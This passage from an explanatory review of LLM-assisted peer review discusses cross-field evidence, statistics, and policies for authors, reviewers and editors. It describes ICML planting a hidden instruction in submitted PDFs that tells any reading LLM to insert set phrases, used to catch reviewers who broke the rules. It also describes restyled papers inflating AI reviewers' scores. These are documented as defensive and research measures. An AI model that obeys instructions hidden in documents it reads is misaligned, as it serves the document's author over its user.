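No two studies in the table differ in only one column. The ophthalmology and cardiology studies differ in all five columns, so their conflicting results are not evidence that models review cardiology papers better than ophthalmology papers.

The same goes for the biologists who preferred human reviews and the computer scientists at AAAI who rated AI reviews higher on most criteria.

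Changing the prompt can make a larger difference than changing the field. In the planted-error test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found far more errors in both astrophysics and machine learning with a long prompt than with a one-sentence prompt. The two fields differed by 14 points with the long prompt but hardly at all with the short one.

The human reviews that a model is compared with vary even within one publisher. For four of the 82 papers in the study by Kim and colleagues, none of the human comments qualified as correct, significant and well evidenced, while another paper had 36 that did. The overlap between a model and referees also depends on what the referees choose to write about. GPT-5 made 46% of the criticisms that Fichtl and colleagues classed as essential but only 12% of the minor ones, so its overlap would probably be lower at a journal whose referees raise more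 minor points.

AI judges are a particular problem when comparing results across fields. A paper on batteries reported a Coulombic efficiency (the charge a battery returns as a share of the charge put in) above 100%, and GPT-5.2 criticised this. The AI judge that Kim and colleagues tested rated the criticism as significant. Two scientists rated it as not significant, because battery researchers know that values slightly above 100% are a measurement artefact. If the reviewer and the judge are both models that lack knowledge of a field's conventions, the judge will miss the mistakes that people test in a new field to find.

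### One team, two venues

Using the same models at two venues doesn't isolate the effect of the field either. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 covered 52% of the human reviewers' criticisms at ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*, but this difference alone doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at reviewing papers outside machine learning.

The team wanted journal papers they could assess themselves, so they searched for titles with terms such as "transformer", "language model" and "fine-tuning". The subject area therefore hardly changed between ICLR and the journal, but the prompt did. GPT-5 filled in ICLR's form one field at a time and wrote a single report for the journal, and its average review shrank from 3,447 words to 1,306. The journal sample also had no rejected papers.

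Agreement between human reviewers fell even more steeply, from 27% at ICLR to 14% at the journal. GPT-5 covered 1.9 times as much as a human reviewer at ICLR and 2.4 times as much at the journal, so by this measure it did slightly better at the journal. Raw overlap at one venue is therefore a poor guide to overlap at another. The comparison with a second human reviewer at the same venue is more likely to carry over.

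Liang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers varied widely across the *Nature* family, even with one prompt and one method of matching. But this overlap had a correlation of 0.80 with agreement between human reviewers, so differences in human agreement could account for roughly two thirds of the variation between journals (0.80² = 0.64). The rest could come from the field, the kind of paper or chance.

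### The same models in physics, biology and medicine

Kim and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of fields. They used the same models, prompt, tools and rating questions for 38 papers in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in health.

Their main results pool the three areas, though. GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the top-rated human on the composite across all the papers (p = 0.009), but this doesn't establish that it did so in physics or medicine alone.

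The samples are also too small to give precise scores for each area. With 81 papers, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's composite score runs from 52.3% to 67.4%, or about 8 points either way. If papers vary as much within each area as they do overall, the margin of error would be about 11 points for the physical sciences, 12 for biology and 18 for health. The scores for health and the physical sciences would have to differ by more than about 21 points before we could rule out chance.

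The study's areas are also broad. The physical sciences include seven papers in physics, seven in optics and four in chemistry, and ten of the study's 27 subject categories have only one paper each.

A statistical model of the ratings gives a rough upper limit on how much the field could matter. It attributes 25% of the variation in correctness, and 27% to 29% of the variation in significance and evidence, to differences between papers. Since every paper belongs to one field, these percentages include any differences between fields, along with differences in the quality of the papers and the strictness of the scientists who did the rating. But the limit applies to human and AI comments together, so AI comments could still be better than human ones in one field and worse in another.

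The reliability of feedback probably varies somewhat between fields. The scientists' most common complaint was that the models failed to account for a field's norms. A model that applies the same standard of sample size or reproducibility to every field should do worst in fields whose norms differ most from that standard.

Kim and colleagues warn that their numbers may not hold at specialised journals, because *Nature* journals publish for a broad readership. Their prompt also used *Nature*'s review criteria, one of which is whether the results interest people from several disciplines. Criticising a paper for lacking such broad interest would be useless at a journal that publishes any sound study.

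### What 27 out of 40 can tell us

Large differences between small studies are often just chance. In the cardiology study, the AI reviews agreed with the editor on 27 of 40 manuscripts, or 67.5%. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for such a share, the Wilson method, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p = 0.675$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$. The result is an interval from 52% to 80%. At 52%, the models would be hardly better than a reviewer who gave every manuscript the same verdict, because the journal had accepted half of them. At 80%, they would be well above the 71.9% that the majority of human reviewers achieved.

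With four times as many manuscripts and the same rate of agreement (108 of 160), the interval would be roughly half as wide, from 60% to 74%. If another team tested the same models on 40 neurology manuscripts and found 50% agreement, the gap of 17.5 points would be within the margin of error, which is about 20 points for a difference between two samples of 40.

These intervals also reflect only chance variation in which manuscripts were sampled. They don't reflect differences between journals, and adding manuscripts from the same journal doesn't change that. AAAI-26 had 22,977 papers with AI reviews, enough for a precise estimate, but all were submitted to one conference in one year, so they count as only one venue when judging whether a result holds elsewhere. Liang and colleagues' 15 journals are a better guide to that, even though they had far fewer papers.

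### Fields with little evidence

*MMReview* (2025) is one of the few benchmarks built to cover many disciplines. It has 240 samples from 17 fields, or about 14 per field. That is enough to notice when a model fails completely in a field, but not to measure a moderate difference.

None of the studies in the table covers the humanities. A history referee may have to judge whether a letter from 1780 supports the author's reading of it. A planted-error test with altered numbers gives little evidence of whether a model could do that.

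Qualitative research is hardly better covered, since nearly all of King and Worthington's drafts were quantitative. Suppose an anthropologist spends two years in one village and writes about how families settle debts. A model trained on medical trials and machine learning papers might ask for a larger sample and a control group, which would miss the purpose of the study. The scientists found the same kind of mistake in the natural sciences. It could be more common in qualitative research, but someone would have to test that.

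None of the 82 papers that Kim and colleagues used are in pure mathematics. The nearest substitute is theory papers in machine learning, whose authors reported at ICML that an AI tool had found real gaps. But a theorem in such a paper usually supports a method, and reviewers also have experiments to discuss, whereas the proof may be all there is to review in a mathematics paper.

There is even less evidence for manuscripts in languages other than English. A model might interpret a Spanish manuscript correctly but miss relevant Spanish-language research in its web search.

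Less selective journals are a partial exception. Shen and colleagues included transplantation papers from all four quartiles of a journal ranking, but they had the models guess the quartile instead of writing comments. Rejected ICLR papers are another substitute for submissions to less selective journals, and GPT-4 agreed with reviewers most often on those papers. Models could well be more useful at less selective journals, because more of the manuscripts there have serious flaws and the models' warnings should therefore be right more often.

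At least one small test has been done in computer architecture, the design of processors and other hardware. Wu's tool chose AI reviewers to suit each of 20 papers, and these reviewers fitted the papers better than randomly chosen ones. The improvement was about three times as large for some papers as for others, which Wu attributes to how well the tool's review database covered each subfield. Results can therefore vary widely even within one branch of computer science.

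### A study that would settle the matter

The quickest useful experiment would be to have one current model review the manuscripts from both the ophthalmology and cardiology studies, once with each study's prompt. Raters who didn't know the source of the reviews would then score every review on both studies' scales. This would separate the effects of the prompt and the scale from any difference between the two sets of manuscripts. It wouldn't show whether the specialty itself matters, because each set comes from only a few journals.

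A general answer needs a larger study, which could cover, for example, cardiology, machine learning, economics, history and pure mathematics. In each field, several journals, some selective and some not, would ask authors on the day of submission for permission to use their manuscripts. The study would then include papers the journals later reject, in the version the referees read, and would collect them before there are any reviews a model could have seen.

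Two models would then review every manuscript twice, first with one general prompt for all fields and then with a prompt written by editors in the manuscript's field. If the editors' prompt removed most of a field's disadvantage, that disadvantage would come more from the instructions than from the models' abilities.

Specialists would rate the comments with the questions that Kim and colleagues used, plus one about whether the criticism is too severe for the field. To keep the comparison fair, each human review would be cut to its most important comments, and an editor would put all the comments into one format so that raters couldn't easily recognise the source. The researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance.

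Judging from the spread in Kim and colleagues' data, a study would need about 110 papers per field, or 550 for five fields, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two fields in a model's lead over the best human reviewer. At the pace of Kim and colleagues' scientists, rating each paper once would take roughly 2,400 hours, about five times as long as those scientists worked. Rating each paper twice would double that.

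Testing the effect of language would be much cheaper. Professional translators could translate 100 of the manuscripts into Spanish and Chinese, and the same model would review each version. Since the research, field and prompt would stay the same, a consistent drop in comment quality would have to come from the language or the translation.

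## What should authors, reviewers and editors use it for?

Nobody can yet predict how often a particular model will be wrong about a given paper in fields such as history or cardiology. This uncertainty matters least to authors, who can check each comment before acting on it, so the case for using LLM feedback is strongest for them.

### Authors: check a few comments before submitting

Life scientists also voted for this use more than any other. Turner suggests giving a current frontier model the manuscript and the journal's reviewer guidelines, then drafting the reply you would write to a human reviewer who raised the same points. He mentions Paul Bloom, a journal editor who tried Claude on a paper he had already submitted elsewhere. Claude's review recommended rejection and two more studies, and Bloom wished he had run the paper through Claude before submitting it.

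The studies of specificity, correctness and cost suggest a stricter procedure:

1. Give the model everything a referee would get, including the supplement. Use a tool that doesn't train on uploads, and ask your co-authors first.
2. Ask for at most five comments, each tied to a place in the paper.
3. Check every comment against the paper before thinking about how to respond.
4. Sort the comments that survive by whether they could change a conclusion.
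5. Estimate how much work each one needs, and drop those that aren't worth it.

The request could read:

> Review this manuscript for the journal named below. Report at most five serious problems, starting with the most serious, and don't add minor ones to reach five. For each, name the passage or table, say which conclusion the problem affects, and suggest the change that would fix it with the least work. Search the supplement before saying that anything is missing.

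The last sentence won't always work. In the ActReview test, GPT-5.1 described a weakness in more than two thirds of the cases where it should have answered "None", so authors should expect some filler even in a list of five.

Suppose the authors of the invented blood pressure trial get these comments:

| Comment | What the authors find | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Table 3 leaves out the 61 patients who dropped out, 44 of them from the app group | Correct, and the main result depends on it | Redo the analysis before anything else |
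| The paper tests 14 subgroups, so the larger effect in patients over 70 may be chance | Partly right, since there are 8 subgroups | Call the finding exploratory |
| A third group with paper reminders would show whether the app is better than any reminder | Correct, but it needs a new trial | Add a sentence to the limitations |
| The paper doesn't describe how nurses measured blood pressure | Wrong, because the supplement does | Drop it, but mention the supplement in the methods |
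| The vertical axis of Figure 2 has no units | Correct and trivial | Fix it last |

The first comment could change the whole paper. Say each group had 120 patients, and pressure fell by 10 points among the 76 who finished with the app and by 4 points among the 103 who finished with usual care. If the authors assume that nobody who dropped out improved at all, the average falls become

$$\frac{76 \times 10}{120} \approx 6.3 \qquad \frac{103 \times 4}{120} \approx 3.4$$

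The app's advantage shrinks from 6 points to about 3. That assumption is deliberately harsh, and a statistician would try others too, but the authors now know that their main result depends on patients they left out.

The criticism in the subgroup comment is valid despite a miscount that might lead the authors to dismiss it. If the app worked equally well for everyone, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false difference 34% of the time ($1 - 0.95^8$).

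After revising, authors can repeat the request in a fresh conversation, preferably with a different model. A second run sometimes finds an error the first missed. Authors should stop once the new comments are mostly wrong or trivial. The paper may still have errors even if the model finds none, so authors should still ask a colleague who knows the field to read it.

Authors should also ignore the model's verdict, because an "accept" is worthless to them if almost every paper gets one. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language processing conference. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. Verma contrasts this with the conference's acceptance rate of less than 25%. The sample may have contained a larger share of accepted papers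 than the conference's submissions did, which would make the contrast less stark for o3 and GPT-5.

### Reviewers: read the paper first

Many reviewers already use models. At ICLR 2026, a detector classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Verma cites a recent survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing. But in *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, 70.3% of medical reviewers said in spring 2025 that they had never used a chatbot for reviewing.

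These figures measure different things. A reviewer who uses ChatGPT to correct grammar would count as a user in a survey, but a detector shouldn't class the whole review as AI-generated. The medical survey is also older, and only 1.9% of the people it reached by email responded. Reviewers who use a chatbot against a journal's rules may not want to admit it, even anonymously.

Of the medical reviewers who responded, 11.2% always or often used a chatbot to help with feedback to authors. Among early-career researchers, 36.6% had tried one for reviewing, compared with 25.4% of senior researchers. Only 60 of 1,067 respondents had taken any training on chatbots at their institution.

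The strictest rules concern confidentiality. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), describes a submitted manuscript as the authors' private property and warns that revealing its details early may harm them. ICMJE, which publishes recommendations for medical journals, added a section on AI in January 2026. Under its *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission first, tell the journal if they used AI, and make sure the output is valid.

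ICMJE is less clear about who can allow a manuscript to be uploaded to a tool that doesn't guarantee confidentiality. The passage for reviewers leaves this to the journal, but ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* requires the authors' explicit permission, so a careful reviewer would want permission from both the journal and the authors.

The publisher Elsevier goes further. According to *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), its reviewers may use a private tool to improve the wording of a report they wrote themselves, or for a general literature search. But they must not paste in any part of the manuscript, including its data and findings, even if the tool is private.

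Reviewers who follow the rule can get a chatbot's help mainly with the comments that are least worth polishing. They can safely paste in "Please add more detail on the methods", but not the comment about Table 3, which contains the number of dropouts and the trial's main finding.

ICML allows more under the permissive of its two 2026 policies, and gives an example of how to work:

1. Read the paper, and ask a model to explain difficult mathematics or find related work.
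2. Away from the model, write the summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and overall judgement, with three main reasons for it.
3. Use the model to polish the finished review, and watch for anything it invents.

The second step protects the reviewer's independence. Baumann and colleagues point to other tasks, such as labelling data, where people's answers shifted after they saw a model's output. If three reviewers all start from a model's list of weaknesses, an area chair may get three versions of the same review.

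The policy also bans asking a model for weaknesses at any stage, which rules out the use best supported by evidence. Models have found errors in code and statistics that every human reviewer of a paper missed, while there is much less evidence for polishing. If a journal allows it and provides a secure tool, a reviewer could finish a report, then ask the model what the report missed and add only the points they can confirm in the manuscript.

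A reviewer who passes on a false criticism is responsible for it. ICML can discipline reviewers for hallucinated content under either policy. Disclosure doesn't remove that responsibility, but it helps the editor. Elsevier's suggested statement names the tool and the reason for using it, and Panda says reviewers needn't mention basic spelling and grammar checks. Marking which comments came from the model would be even more useful, so the editor knows which ones to check.

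Confidentiality hardly matters in open reviewing of preprints, which are already public, but undeclared or unchecked AI use is still a problem. The preprint review site PREreview has found reviews that looked AI-written but didn't declare it, as well as reviewers who declared their AI use but published several reviews very quickly. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, says the site expects humans to write all reviews and wants AI use to be transparent without punishing anyone. The fast reviewers show that disclosure alone is not enough, because readers still don't know whether anyone checked the comments.

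### Editors: choose a rule that someone can enforce

The rules differ most on whether reviewers may put a manuscript into an AI tool. As of May 2024, Springer Nature's *AI use by peer reviewers* asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts while the publisher explored safe tools for them.

| Rules | Can a reviewer upload the manuscript? | What else can AI do? |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, Policy A | No | Nothing beyond ordinary search and spelling tools |
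| ICML 2026, Policy B | Yes, if the tool doesn't train on it and limits how long it keeps it | Explain the paper, find related work, polish the review |
| Elsevier, August 2026 | No | Improve wording and structure, search the literature in general terms |
| Springer Nature, May 2024 | No | Support the evaluation, if the reviewer declares it |
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Only with assured confidentiality or explicit permission | Whatever the journal's policy allows |

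ICLR let reviewers use a model in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. The 21% of its reviews classed as AI-generated is therefore not a violation rate, although reviewers who did not disclose their use broke the rules.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that ICML offered two policies because its community was divided. Authors could insist on Policy A, but then had to accept it in their own reviewing. Reviewers stated a preference, and the chairs did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B.

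ICML then checked whether reviewers kept their word. It hid an instruction in each submitted PDF telling any LLM that read the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The chairs drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of guessing a given pair was less than one in ten billion.

The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of having their own papers considered. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). People checked every case by hand, and the chairs put the chance of even one false match at one in 10,000.

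ICML did enforce its policy against the most careless reviewers, so Baumann and colleagues go too far in calling a policy like this impossible to enforce. But the 1% is a minimum, because the method only catches reviewers who give the PDF to a model and copy out the answer, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The chairs also didn't judge whether the flagged reviews were bad, so the episode shows an editor only that reviewers broke their promises.

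Li would let editors discard a review if they strongly suspect that AI wrote all of it. He admits that a reviewer can always claim to have used AI only for polishing. Editors who act on suspicion would therefore sometimes punish honest reviewers, perhaps especially those who need help with English. He also suggests a gentler measure, in which the journal's system warns reviewers before they submit that their text looks AI-generated. This might deter many of them, with almost no downside.

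Some journals and funders are trying models themselves. *NEJM AI* has a fast track that combines human and AI review and handles selected papers within seven days, according to Scalene (2025), a newsletter about peer review. Editors select the papers, so ordinary submissions may not be handled as quickly. The seven-day figure also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions.

Scalene also reports that UKRI, the British public research funder, has given researchers access to data on nearly 2,000 grant applications. They will test whether AI tools can predict reviewers' scores and funding recommendations. Starting with past applications is sensible because no applicant's funding depends on the result, but a tool could predict the scores well by copying reviewers' prejudices.

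### Testing a tool on a journal's own manuscripts

A journal can do better by testing whether the tool finds known problems. Suppose a cardiology journal takes 80 manuscripts from its archive, each in the version the referees first read. In 40 of them, a referee or a later reader documented a serious flaw. No one has found a serious flaw in the other 40 since publication, including two specialists who rechecked them.

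The journal needs either a tool that keeps manuscripts confidential or the authors' permission. The journal should block the tool's web access to the published versions and prefer manuscripts newer than the model. Before the first run, it should finalize the prompt and decide what result would be good enough.

Two specialists then judge every serious criticism without knowing whether it came from the tool or an original referee. Including a referee's report matters because a 60% detection rate can look poor on its own, even if a typical referee found 40%.

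Suppose the tool finds 24 of the 40 flaws and makes a false serious claim about 4 of the 40 sound papers. The 95% intervals run from 45% to 74% for detection and from 4% to 23% for false alarms. If one in ten submissions to this journal has a serious flaw, 40% of the tool's flags would be right. That share would be 18% at the worst ends of both intervals and 67% at the best ends. A test on 80 manuscripts is therefore enough to reject a bad tool, but too small to justify letting a promising one screen submissions.

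Baumann and colleagues want venues to test for manipulation too. The journal could have a model rewrite 20 of the manuscripts in a more confident style, without changing the research, and check whether the criticisms get milder. Baumann and colleagues also want venues to publish the prompt and model version. But publishing the prompt could make manipulation easier, because authors could test their drafts against it before submitting. AAAI kept its prompts secret for that reason.

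If the tool passes the archive test, the journal should next run it on new submissions and withhold the output from editors until they have decided. This shows how the tool handles current papers at no risk to authors. To learn whether AI reviews improve editors' decisions, the journal would need to pick half the submissions at random and give editors the AI review only for those. The journal should repeat the archive test whenever the model changes.

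### Should authors have to answer an official AI review?

Li is mostly worried about ordinary journal review, in which authors must answer every comment. He once saw an AI produce more than 30 points on a paper he was reviewing. At half an hour per reply, the authors would need more than 15 hours, and some of the replies would only explain why a comment is wrong. He is less concerned about AI reviews that authors can ignore.

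Baumann and colleagues object instead to the effect of using the same reviewer for everybody. Human reviewers make different mistakes, so their errors partly cancel out. If three independent referees each have a 40% chance of missing a flaw, all three miss it only 6% of the time ($0.4^3$). Three runs of a model that can't recognise the flaw will all miss it. Real referees aren't fully independent either, but their mistakes overlap less than models' mistakes do.

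A shared reviewer is also easier to game. The team had GPT models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without new experiments, and AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. This is good evidence against letting AI scores influence acceptance, but weaker evidence against AI reviews that give comments and no score, like the ones at AAAI-26.

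They also compared how well human and AI review scores distinguish accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones. If you pick one of each at random, the average human score is higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the scores in AI-generated reviews. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that human judgement is better. The human scores had helped to decide which papers got in, and most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, so averaging removed more noise from the human scores.

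Defenders of AI review reply that critics compare it with an ideal reviewer. Turner reports that Bloom thinks the fair comparison is with the median reviewer, who is tired, overworked and unpaid. King and Worthington used a higher standard, comparing Claude with well-paid reviewers, and Claude still did better. They propose that journals publish an official prompt for AI review. Authors would submit the resulting review with their paper, plus a letter about any points they still dispute. The editor would read a second AI review, generated with a private prompt, and use human reviewers for hard cases.

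The evidence shows that defenders of AI review are right that a good current model can write a more useful review than many human referees do. It also shows that models tend to repeat one another and that restyling a paper can raise the scores they give it. These findings are compatible because the first concerns a single review and the others concern what happens when every paper gets the same reviewer. King and Worthington say they didn't measure the collective consequences of switching to AI.

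Nobody has tested whether official AI reviews lead to better decisions, or whether they are worth authors' time when a reply is compulsory. Two conference experiments from 2026 come close to testing this. NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work alone, use an LLM freely or get structured help from one, and area chairs judged the reviews without knowing which group each came from. EMNLP showed authors AI reviews only after the rebuttal period and asked how accurate and relevant they were. Neither experiment required authors to reply to an AI review, so neither can resolve Li's objection.

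Other parts of the dispute are about values. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews, and better models wouldn't necessarily change their minds. Someone also has to be accountable when a journal rejects a sound paper. An editor who wants to use AI reviews anyway can avoid much of the harm by checking the comments first, choosing the two or three that need a reply, and telling the authors they may ignore the rest.
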